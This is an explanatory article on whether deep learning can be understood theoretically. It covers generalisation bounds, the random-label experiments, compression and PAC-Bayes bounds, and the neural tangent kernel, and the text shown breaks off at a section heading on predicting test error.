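# Can deep learning be understood theoretically? Neural tangent kernels, the information bottleneck and the search for mathematical structure in neural networks

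## What is there to explain inside a deep network, and what would count as a theory?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with many layers. These networks write code, translate between languages and produce images that people can hardly tell from photographs. Their makers choose a network's structure, a large collection of examples and a procedure for adjusting the network to the examples, but do not program these abilities in. The procedure sets the network's internal numbers, more than a trillion of them in some models. Anyone who runs the training can read all of these numbers, but nobody has a theory from which the result of training can be derived. The question is whether such a theory is possible.

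### Networks and training

The unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum $z$ through a fixed curve, the activation function. Two common choices are

$$\tanh(z) = \frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

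Tanh maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5, and inputs 1 and 3, its sum is −0.5. Tanh turns this into about −0.46, and ReLU turns it into 0.

Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If $W_\ell$ is the table (matrix) of weights in layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ its list of biases and $\phi$ the activation function, the network is the chain

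$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

and a last layer, usually without $\phi$, gives the output $f(x;\theta)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together, and people often just say "weights" for both. Without the activation function the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer of weighted sums could not.

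The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. The list of activations $h_\ell$ that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026), has 61 layers, a hidden dimension (roughly, a width) of 7,168 and 1.6 trillion weights. Of these weights, 49 billion act on any one token, which is a word or a piece of one. The layers of such a model also have components that relate tokens to one another, but these layers too consist largely of weighted sums and activation functions.

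Training starts from random weights, each typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's spread is smaller for wider layers, so that the sums don't shrink or grow too much from layer to layer. The weights are random because two neurons in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and remain copies of each other.

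The loss puts a number on how badly the network does on the training examples. For $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a desired output $y_i$, the squared-error loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

Language models use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Either way, the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss would rise with each weight, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, over and over:

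$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would take too much computation, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, or a refinement of it. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0002. Settings like these, which people choose and gradient descent does not adjust, are called hyperparameters.

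Training error is a network's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on new ones. A network can reach zero training error just by memorising the examples, but the goal is generalisation, which is good performance on examples that were not in the training data. Many modern networks generalise well even though they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly.

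### Full access, poor understanding

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of deep learning, all of which are explicit: an architecture, a dataset, a task (the loss) and a learning rule with its starting weights. An experimenter can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, and can rerun training with one setting changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The paper describes the obstacle to a theory as "not opacity, but complexity".

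Even two weights are enough to show where the complexity comes from. Take a network with one neuron per layer and no activation function, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, and let the task be to multiply the input by some number $s$. If the inputs have an average square of one, the loss comes (up to a constant factor) to $\tfrac12(s - w_2 w_1)^2$, and gradient descent adds

$$\eta\,(s - w_2 w_1)\,w_2$$

to $w_1$. The correction to the first weight contains the second, and the correction to the second contains the first. With two weights a patient person can still solve the equations. In a real network each correction depends on a vast number of other weights, activation functions switch neurons on and off along the way, and the data enter too, although nobody has a simple description of, say, the text of the web. Running the training does produce the answer. But that is the experiment itself, and a theory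 should supply at least part of the answer without it.

Kunin compared designing neural networks with designing bridges in an interview that Imbue, an AI company that funded the work, published alongside the paper. Engineers design the bridge itself and can calculate when it will fall, whereas people who build neural networks design only the conditions under which the network will form.

Whether a complex network can be understood depends on what "understand" means. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, took understanding to require a compact description. A network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than a hundred lines of code, which people understand. But after training it has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could explain how it tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing at them. Noughts and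 crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and they suspected that recognising images is more like Go. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret. Most of what such a network holds comes from the world, which is full of facts that follow from no principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They advised looking for understanding in the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and expecting to learn much less from the trained weights.

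This is a strong argument against seeking a short description that reproduces everything a trained network can do, but a weaker one against seeking a coarser description. Nobody can describe a gas atom by atom either, yet temperature and pressure are enough for many purposes. Lillicrap and Kording anticipated that reply and rejected it for brains, because atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime's history. Simon and colleagues take the opposite view of artificial networks. They expect averages over many weights and examples to follow simple laws even where single weights do not. The theory they hope for, which they call learning mechanics, would leave out the balloons, and by its own standards it would be right to do so.

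### Building without a theory

Meanwhile, practitioners rely on trial and error. While DeepSeek was training its V4 models, the loss kept jumping upwards. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only until the next jump. The engineers traced the problem to extreme values in the layers where a router sends each token to a few of several hundred sub-networks, and they found two remedies. One was to have the router use slightly out-of-date weights. The other was to cut off extreme values by keeping one part of the activation function between −10 and 10. Both worked, but DeepSeek wrote that a full theoretical understanding of why "remains an open question".

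AI agents can now improve training recipes by trial and error. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that proposed changes to three small public training programs, ran them and read the scores, with no human choosing among the proposals. The agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke one of the rules on size, time or accuracy. The benchmark score rose by 38.7% on one of the three tasks, and the gains on the other two were 4.59% and 0.81%. This kind of search works without a theory, but the reason the new recipes are better remains to be found.

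How much large developers spend on experimentation is hard to know. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The rest was not all trial and error, since it also includes basic research and the generation of synthetic training data. Theory also plays some part in practice. Simon and colleagues point to a rule, derived from the mathematics of very wide networks, for carrying a good learning rate over from a small model to a large one.

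### Four things a theory might deliver

People who ask for a theory of deep learning want different things. Some want a proven bound on error. Others want a numerical prediction that an experiment can check, or an explanation of why gradient descent reached these weights and not others. Still others want to know what computation the trained network performs. Success at one of these implies little about the rest, so a proposed theory should be judged by which of them it achieves and for which networks.

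Guarantees have become possible for fairly large models, at a price. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a language model with four billion weights and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check. They then proved, with 95% confidence, a minimum for its accuracy on new problems of the same kind. In all four of their subject areas, which included mathematics and programming, the minimum lay within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured. The main penalty in the bound grows roughly as

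$$\sqrt{C/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of training problems and $C$ the number of bits it takes to write down the change that training made to the weights. A tight bound therefore needs a very small change. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" model freely, then trained a "student" to imitate it through a handful of adjustable numbers, and finally rounded each of those to one of five values. When they skipped these measures and used a standard fine-tuning method on the same model, the bound was worthless. The guarantee also lapses if the new problems come from a different source. And because it depends only on the size of the change and the score on the training problems, it would hold whatever the network was doing inside.

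For a prediction, consider how a language model improves with more text. Its loss falls towards a floor, and the distance to the floor shrinks as a power of the number of training tokens $P$, that is, as $P^{-\alpha}$. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent as

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and $\gamma$ how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the preceding context grows. Once both are known, the formula has no free parameters, and it matched the curves of small models trained from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. But $\gamma$ is too laborious to measure directly from text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models,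 which means the prediction is not quite made from the text alone.

The two-weight network from earlier can also illustrate training. Suppose both weights start at the same small value $w$. While $w$ stays small, each step adds about $\eta s w$ to it, so it grows exponentially, and it grows faster when $s$ is larger. As Simon and colleagues recount, Saxe and co-workers showed in 2014 that a deep network without activation functions can break up into many independent systems of this type, given suitable inputs and starting weights. Each system has its own $s$, which measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs goes with one pattern in the outputs. It follows that the network learns the strongest relation first, then the next strongest, and so on. Ordinary networks, which have activation functions, also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but the result of Saxe and co-workers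 only suggests why and doesn't prove it.

Researchers look for a mechanism by analysing a network after it has been trained. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned to add numbers the way a clock adds hours, starting again from zero after a fixed total. They found that it turns the numbers into sine and cosine waves and uses trigonometric identities to add them as rotations around a circle. They confirmed this by examining the weights and activations, and by removing parts of the computation, frequency by frequency, to see what stopped working. Knowing the mechanism also let them track how it formed during training, so their work helped explain training as well. But clock addition, like noughts and crosses in Lillicrap and Kording's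 comparison, is a task with a short description. It is far less clear that a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing has a mechanism short enough for a person to read.

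## Why does classical learning theory not explain how deep networks generalise?

According to learning theory developed long before deep learning succeeded, a model that does well on its training examples will do about as well on new ones if it comes from a limited enough class of functions. Deep networks come from a class too rich for this theory to guarantee anything, yet many of them generalise well.

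### How a uniform-convergence bound works

A classifier's test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. If training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and somebody fixes the classifier before looking at any data, its training error is an average over $n$ independent trials. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error then exceeds the training error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is about 0.04 for 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

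Training, however, chooses the classifier after seeing the data, and chooses it for its low training error. If a thousand people toss a coin ten times each, one of them will probably throw ten heads, and that person's coin is still fair. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every function in the class at once. It then doesn't matter which function training picks. The chance that at least one function has a misleading training error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so for a class $\mathcal{H}$ of finite size

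$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a million functions, the square root is about 0.09. With $2^{1000}$ functions, one for each way of assigning two possible labels to the examples, it is about 0.59. Even if the training error is zero, the bound on the error is then higher than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

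For infinite classes, learning theory replaces the number of functions with a measure of richness such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence holds for every data distribution exactly when this dimension is finite. The dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes that the dimension is typically at least the number of weights. The bound is therefore useless when there are fewer examples than weights.

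Perhaps that only means the class is too large. Gradient descent might reach only a small part of it, and a bound for that part might be tight enough to be useful.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on test images.

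The experimenters used the same hyperparameters for the random labels, and training took longer by only a small factor. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

Any bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must have the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs. In the run with random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so a correct bound can't be much below 0.9, which is too large to be useful for the run with true labels. Rademacher complexity, another classical measure, has the same problem because it is defined as the ability of a class to match random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example, doesn't depend on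 the labels either.

Regularisation techniques, which discourage complicated solutions, do not explain generalisation either. Adding a penalty on large weights and randomly cropping the images raised the test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the generalisation occurred without them.

### Why restricting the class further may not help

Real data don't have random labels, so theorists tried bounds that cover only the kind of network that training produces from real data, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated two such bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the number of examples $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose as $m^{0.68}$ because the weights moved further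 from their starting values. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a bound that can rise with more data doesn't explain why the test error falls.

They also constructed a case in which uniform convergence fails however much the class is restricted. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label (+1 or −1), and far more noise coordinates than there are training examples. One pass of gradient descent on a linear classifier amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal moves the score by 4 in the right direction. The noise adds almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 more, because the classifier's weights contain a copy of that input's noise.

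If we reverse the noise in every training input, the score becomes $4 - 32 = -28$ and the classifier gets every input wrong. Reversed noise is exactly as likely as the original, so the altered set is an ordinary sample from the same source. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier together with this sample, so it is close to 1, even though every classifier that training produces has almost no test error. We can exclude a small fraction of samples from the bound, but they must be the same samples for all classifiers, and each classifier has a different bad sample.

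Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Their result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and to training without explicit regularisation. It is hard to avoid under those conditions. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but full of tiny irregularities around the training points.

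### Fitting noise without much harm

Textbooks used to warn that a model with zero training error has probably overfitted. They drew test error against model size as a U-shaped curve, which falls as larger models pick up real patterns, then rises once they fit noise in the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and co-workers extended the curve to much larger models and found a pattern they called double descent. Test error peaked near the size at which a model can just fit the training data exactly, then fell again for larger models, in some cases below the bottom of the U.

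Linear regression shows how this can happen. With as many weights as examples, there is generally one exact fit, which may need huge weights if the labels are noisy. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each extra weight makes it easier to fit the examples while keeping the other weights small.

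Researchers disagree about how general double descent is. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that for several kinds of model the curve returns to a U shape when plotted against the number of parameters the model effectively uses. This argument does not extend to deep networks.

Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Bartlett and co-workers proved it for linear regression in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). The inputs must vary slightly in very many directions that hardly matter for prediction. The regression then stores the noise in those directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs, much as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. But *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the effect generally disappears in linear regression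 when the true relation is not linear.

Overfitting harms deep networks' predictions on new data, though less than textbook theory suggests. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### The reply: count bits, not functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. He reproduces the supposedly mysterious behaviour with well-understood models. One is a polynomial of degree 150 whose coefficients are penalised more heavily at higher powers of $x$. It returns a line when the data lie on a line, yet passes through every point when the data are pure noise. The model can represent a very wide range of functions, but the penalty favours simple ones, a preference Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.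 He holds that deep networks work the same way and that decades-old bounds already cover them.

The simplest of these bounds changes one step in the classical argument. The classical version allots every function an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Instead, fix a code that writes each function as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another, and allot a function with a string of $K$ bits the share $2^{-K}\delta$. The shares add up to at most $\delta$ even for infinitely many functions, and the bound becomes

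$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Any code is allowed, provided it is chosen without using the training data. $K$ is then the compressed length of the network that training found, and the size of the class no longer appears.

For a network with 10 million weights stored at 32 bits each, $K$ is 320 million, and with 50,000 training examples the square root is about 47. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. If the network could instead be compressed to 100,000 bits and were trained on a million examples, the square root would be about 0.19. A training error of 5% would then imply a test error of at most 24%, with 95% confidence.

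The bound is also consistent with the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories hold about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them must contain those bits, so $K$ is at least that large and the square root is at least 1.07. A network that fits the true labels may be far more compressible.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. They replace $K \ln 2$ with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ is from a prior distribution $P$ fixed in advance. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well, the weights don't need to be specified to many decimal places, so the penalty is smaller.

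### What the bounds achieve on real networks

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous error bounds, meaning bounds better than guessing, for networks with many more weights than training examples. They searched for a distribution over weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. For handwritten digits split into two classes, they bounded the error at 16.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

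Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, went further by training networks to be compressible. They let gradient descent adjust only a short list of numbers, from which a fixed random matrix generated the changes to all the weights, and they rounded those numbers to a few levels. Their upper limits on the test error were:

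| Images | Guessing | Prior fixed without data | Prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% as evidence of how tight such bounds can be. But Lotfi and colleagues warn against reading much into bounds that use part of the training data to shape the prior. Simply checking that prior on the remaining data gives a bound about as good, and such a check is close to ordinary testing on held-out examples, which explains little. The 58.2% bound is more useful for explanation, but it is far above the 11–14% error rates of the ordinary networks of Zhang and colleagues. The looser bounds do move in the right direction. Shuffling the pixels makes them worse, and training the network on other images first makes them better.

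Language models brought a further difficulty, because the tokens in a document depend on one another and there are far fewer documents than weights. Early bounds treated whole documents as the examples and required so much compression that the models performed very poorly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treated single tokens as the examples instead. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) refined that approach and applied it to Pythia, a family of openly available models, at about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a computing budget.

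In the worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit), and the bound adds at most 1.8. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the guaranteed maximum of 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45, whereas guessing means choosing among 50,000. The bound also improves as models grow. However, it covers only other possible next tokens after the contexts in the training data, which is narrower than performance on new documents.

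The results from 2026 are mixed. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of internal features a model uses rather than the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, which is only slightly below the 15.62 bits expected from random guessing and about twice the measured loss of 7.37 bits. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports reasonably tight bounds for large language models that classify hateful posts, but these bounds cover only the training of the final classification layer.

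*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) measures a network's complexity from its training curve, as the extra loss the network incurred on examples while it was still learning. This quantity has a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper's bound holds only for a fixed, finite test set.

### Why are the solutions compressible?

All these bounds take a short description as given. They imply that a network with low training error and a small $K$ will generalise, but they don't explain why gradient descent should find such a network. Finzi and colleagues say that the training curve in their own work is evidence that complexity is low, but does not explain why.

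Sterkenburg and colleagues go further. In the classical theory, a theorem links a simple class of functions to a small generalisation gap without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual functions, and what counts as simple depends on the code used to describe them. Compression bounds are valid for any code, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. That depends on the images, text and networks involved, and cannot be derived from the theorem. Wilson would partly agree. He thinks that real-world data and neural networks share a bias towards short descriptions, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have the stronger bias.

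Gradient descent itself may explain why deep networks generalise, since it is provably biased towards small weights in linear regression. Wilson doubts that this is the main cause. He points to experiments in which researchers repeatedly drew random weights until some fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. If that holds more widely, most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, and almost any search will find one.

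Zhang and Louis (2025) offer some support for this view in *Position*. They first showed that many complexity measures are unreliable. Switching to another common variant of gradient descent cut one well-regarded measure, the path norm, from as much as 100,000 to about 0.1, but barely changed test error. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it had nearly the same value for easy and hard image collections. A measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data did rank the collections correctly, and it also tracked how quickly the error falls with more examples. However, Zhang and Louis had to calculate that probability with a Gaussian process, a kernel-based stand-in for the network, so their measure cannot reflect anything that the hidden layers learn.

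## What is the neural tangent kernel, and what does it predict?

Zhang and Louis could use a Gaussian process to approximate a network because neural networks become much simpler as their layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, training by gradient descent becomes kernel regression, an old statistical method whose solution can be written in one line of algebra. The kernel in this regression is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). With it, a theorist can calculate what a very wide network will output after training, how quickly it will learn each part of a task, and how large its test error will be.

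### Prediction by similarity

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each of the $n$ training inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The coefficients $a_i$ have to make the predictions equal the labels on the training inputs. This gives $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. If $\mathbf K$ is the table of kernel values between training inputs, $y$ the list of labels and $k(x)$ the list of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, the solution is

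$$f(x) = k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y.$$

Suppose there are two training inputs with labels 3 and 1, and

$$\mathbf K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The coefficients are 10/3 and −2/3. The second is negative because the first example alone would give a prediction of 1.67 at the second input, which is too high. For a new input with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second, the prediction is about 2.27. If the labels are noisy, an exact fit may be undesirable, so statisticians add a constant $\delta$, called the ridge, to the diagonal of $\mathbf K$.

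Kernel regression is linear regression on a longer list of inputs. The kernel $xx' + x^2x'^2$ is the inner product of the lists $(x, x^2)$ and $(x', x'^2)$, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Regression with this kernel fits a curve $w_1x + w_2x^2$, which is linear in the weights but not in $x$. The list can be infinitely long, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, because the calculation uses only the $n \times n$ table.

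### From gradient descent to a kernel

Statisticians usually choose a kernel by hand. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that every neural network comes with a kernel of its own. To derive it, let the steps of gradient descent be so small that the weights move continuously in time, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. (A different constant factor would only change the unit of time.) If $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ is the residual, the current error on example $i$, the weights move according to

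$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

The chain rule converts this into the movement of the output at any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)\,r_i, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for two inputs if the same small changes to the weights raise the output at both, so correcting an error on one of them also shifts the output on the other. Since the labels don't change, the residuals on the training inputs obey

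$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\mathbf K\,r.$$

The derivation so far is exact and holds for a network of any size, but $\mathbf K$ depends on the weights, which change during training. For the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ from the first section, the kernel is $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,xx'$. If both weights start at 0.1 and the task is to learn $s = 1$, both weights end at 1 and the kernel grows a hundredfold. In general, then, the equation is as hard to solve as the original problem.

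### Why the kernel stands still in a very wide network

Now take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

with random starting weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ centred on zero. The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the output at a sensible size and has the same effect as the usual practice of starting wider layers with smaller weights.

Before training, the output is a sum of $N$ independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, it follows a bell curve when $N$ is large, and the outputs at several inputs jointly follow a multidimensional one. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) recounts that Neal found this result in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Others later extended it to deep networks, to convolutional networks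 that scan an image with many small filters, and to the attention components of transformers.

The kernel of this network is

$$K(x,x') = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Bigr],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. The first term comes from the gradients with respect to the $a_i$, the second from those with respect to the $w_i$. This is an average over $N$ independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it settles on a fixed value as $N$ grows, whatever random weights the network started with.

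Training hardly changes the kernel's value either. The gradient with respect to any single weight is roughly $1/\sqrt N$ in size, so the weight moves by roughly $1/\sqrt N$, which changes the output by order $1/N$. The changes from all $N$ neurons move the output in the required direction, and together they are large enough to fit the labels. But each neuron's activation changes by only about $1/\sqrt N$, so the kernel, which is an average over neurons, changes little.

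Jacot and colleagues proved both results for networks of any depth, by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, let all hidden layers have the same width $N$ and compared the network with its linearisation,

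$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the start of training. This model is linear in the weights but still as nonlinear in the input as the original network. With squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the two outputs stay within a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ of each other for the whole of training. Networks that behave like this are in the lazy regime, in which weights and representations barely move.

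With a fixed kernel, the residuals at time $t$ are $r(t) = e^{-\mathbf Kt}\,r(0)$. As training continues, the prediction for a new input $x$, averaged over the random starting weights, approaches the kernel regression prediction $k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y$. A single network's prediction also includes a random term left over from its starting function, and this term is zero at the training inputs.

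The solution also explains why gradient descent doesn't get stuck. The loss is a complicated function of the weights, but the residuals shrink to zero whenever all the eigenvalues of $\mathbf K$ are positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that these eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs on a sphere if the network has a hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

Lee and colleagues tested whether large finite networks behave as the infinite-width theory predicts. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples, and both the average output and its spread matched the theory's predictions throughout training. A wide residual network, a convolutional type with shortcuts between layers, also stayed close to its linearisation on the full CIFAR-10 training set. It had 1,024 channels (the convolutional equivalent of width) in every layer.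 In general, the gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with greater width and grew with more training data, so a network that is wide enough for a small dataset may be too narrow for a large one.

### Which errors disappear first

In the example with two training inputs, the kernel table has two eigenvectors, which are directions that the table only rescales. They are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.5. If the outputs start at zero and the labels are 3 and 1, the first output is 3 too low and the second is 1 too low. This error consists of a shared part, since both outputs are 2 too low on average, and a difference, since each output's error is 1 away from that average. During training, the shared part decays as $e^{-1.5t}$ and the difference as $e^{-0.5t}$, so the shared part decays at three times the rate.

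| Time | First output (label 3) | Second output (label 1) | Shared error left | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.16 | 22% | 61% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 5% | 37% |
| 4 | 2.86 | 1.13 | 0.2% | 14% |

The second output overshoots its label and then comes back down. The kernel gives the two inputs a high similarity, so the large early error on the first example raises both outputs, and the network learns what the inputs have in common before it learns to distinguish them.

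The kernel matrix for $n$ examples has $n$ eigenvectors, and the error along each decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A smooth pattern of errors has the same sign at neighbouring inputs, so the corrections add up and the eigenvalue tends to be large. If the errors alternate in sign between neighbours, the corrections largely cancel and the eigenvalue is small. Training therefore favours smooth functions, a preference researchers call spectral bias. This helps explain why stopping training early can help, since label noise tends to lie in the directions where the error decays slowly.

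Jacot and colleagues checked the predicted decay on 512 handwritten digits. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from their starting output along a single eigenvector. In theory, the output should move in a straight line towards such a target at an exponential rate, and wider networks matched this more closely. The narrower networks learned faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues suspected was because their kernels grew during training.

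### Predicting the test error

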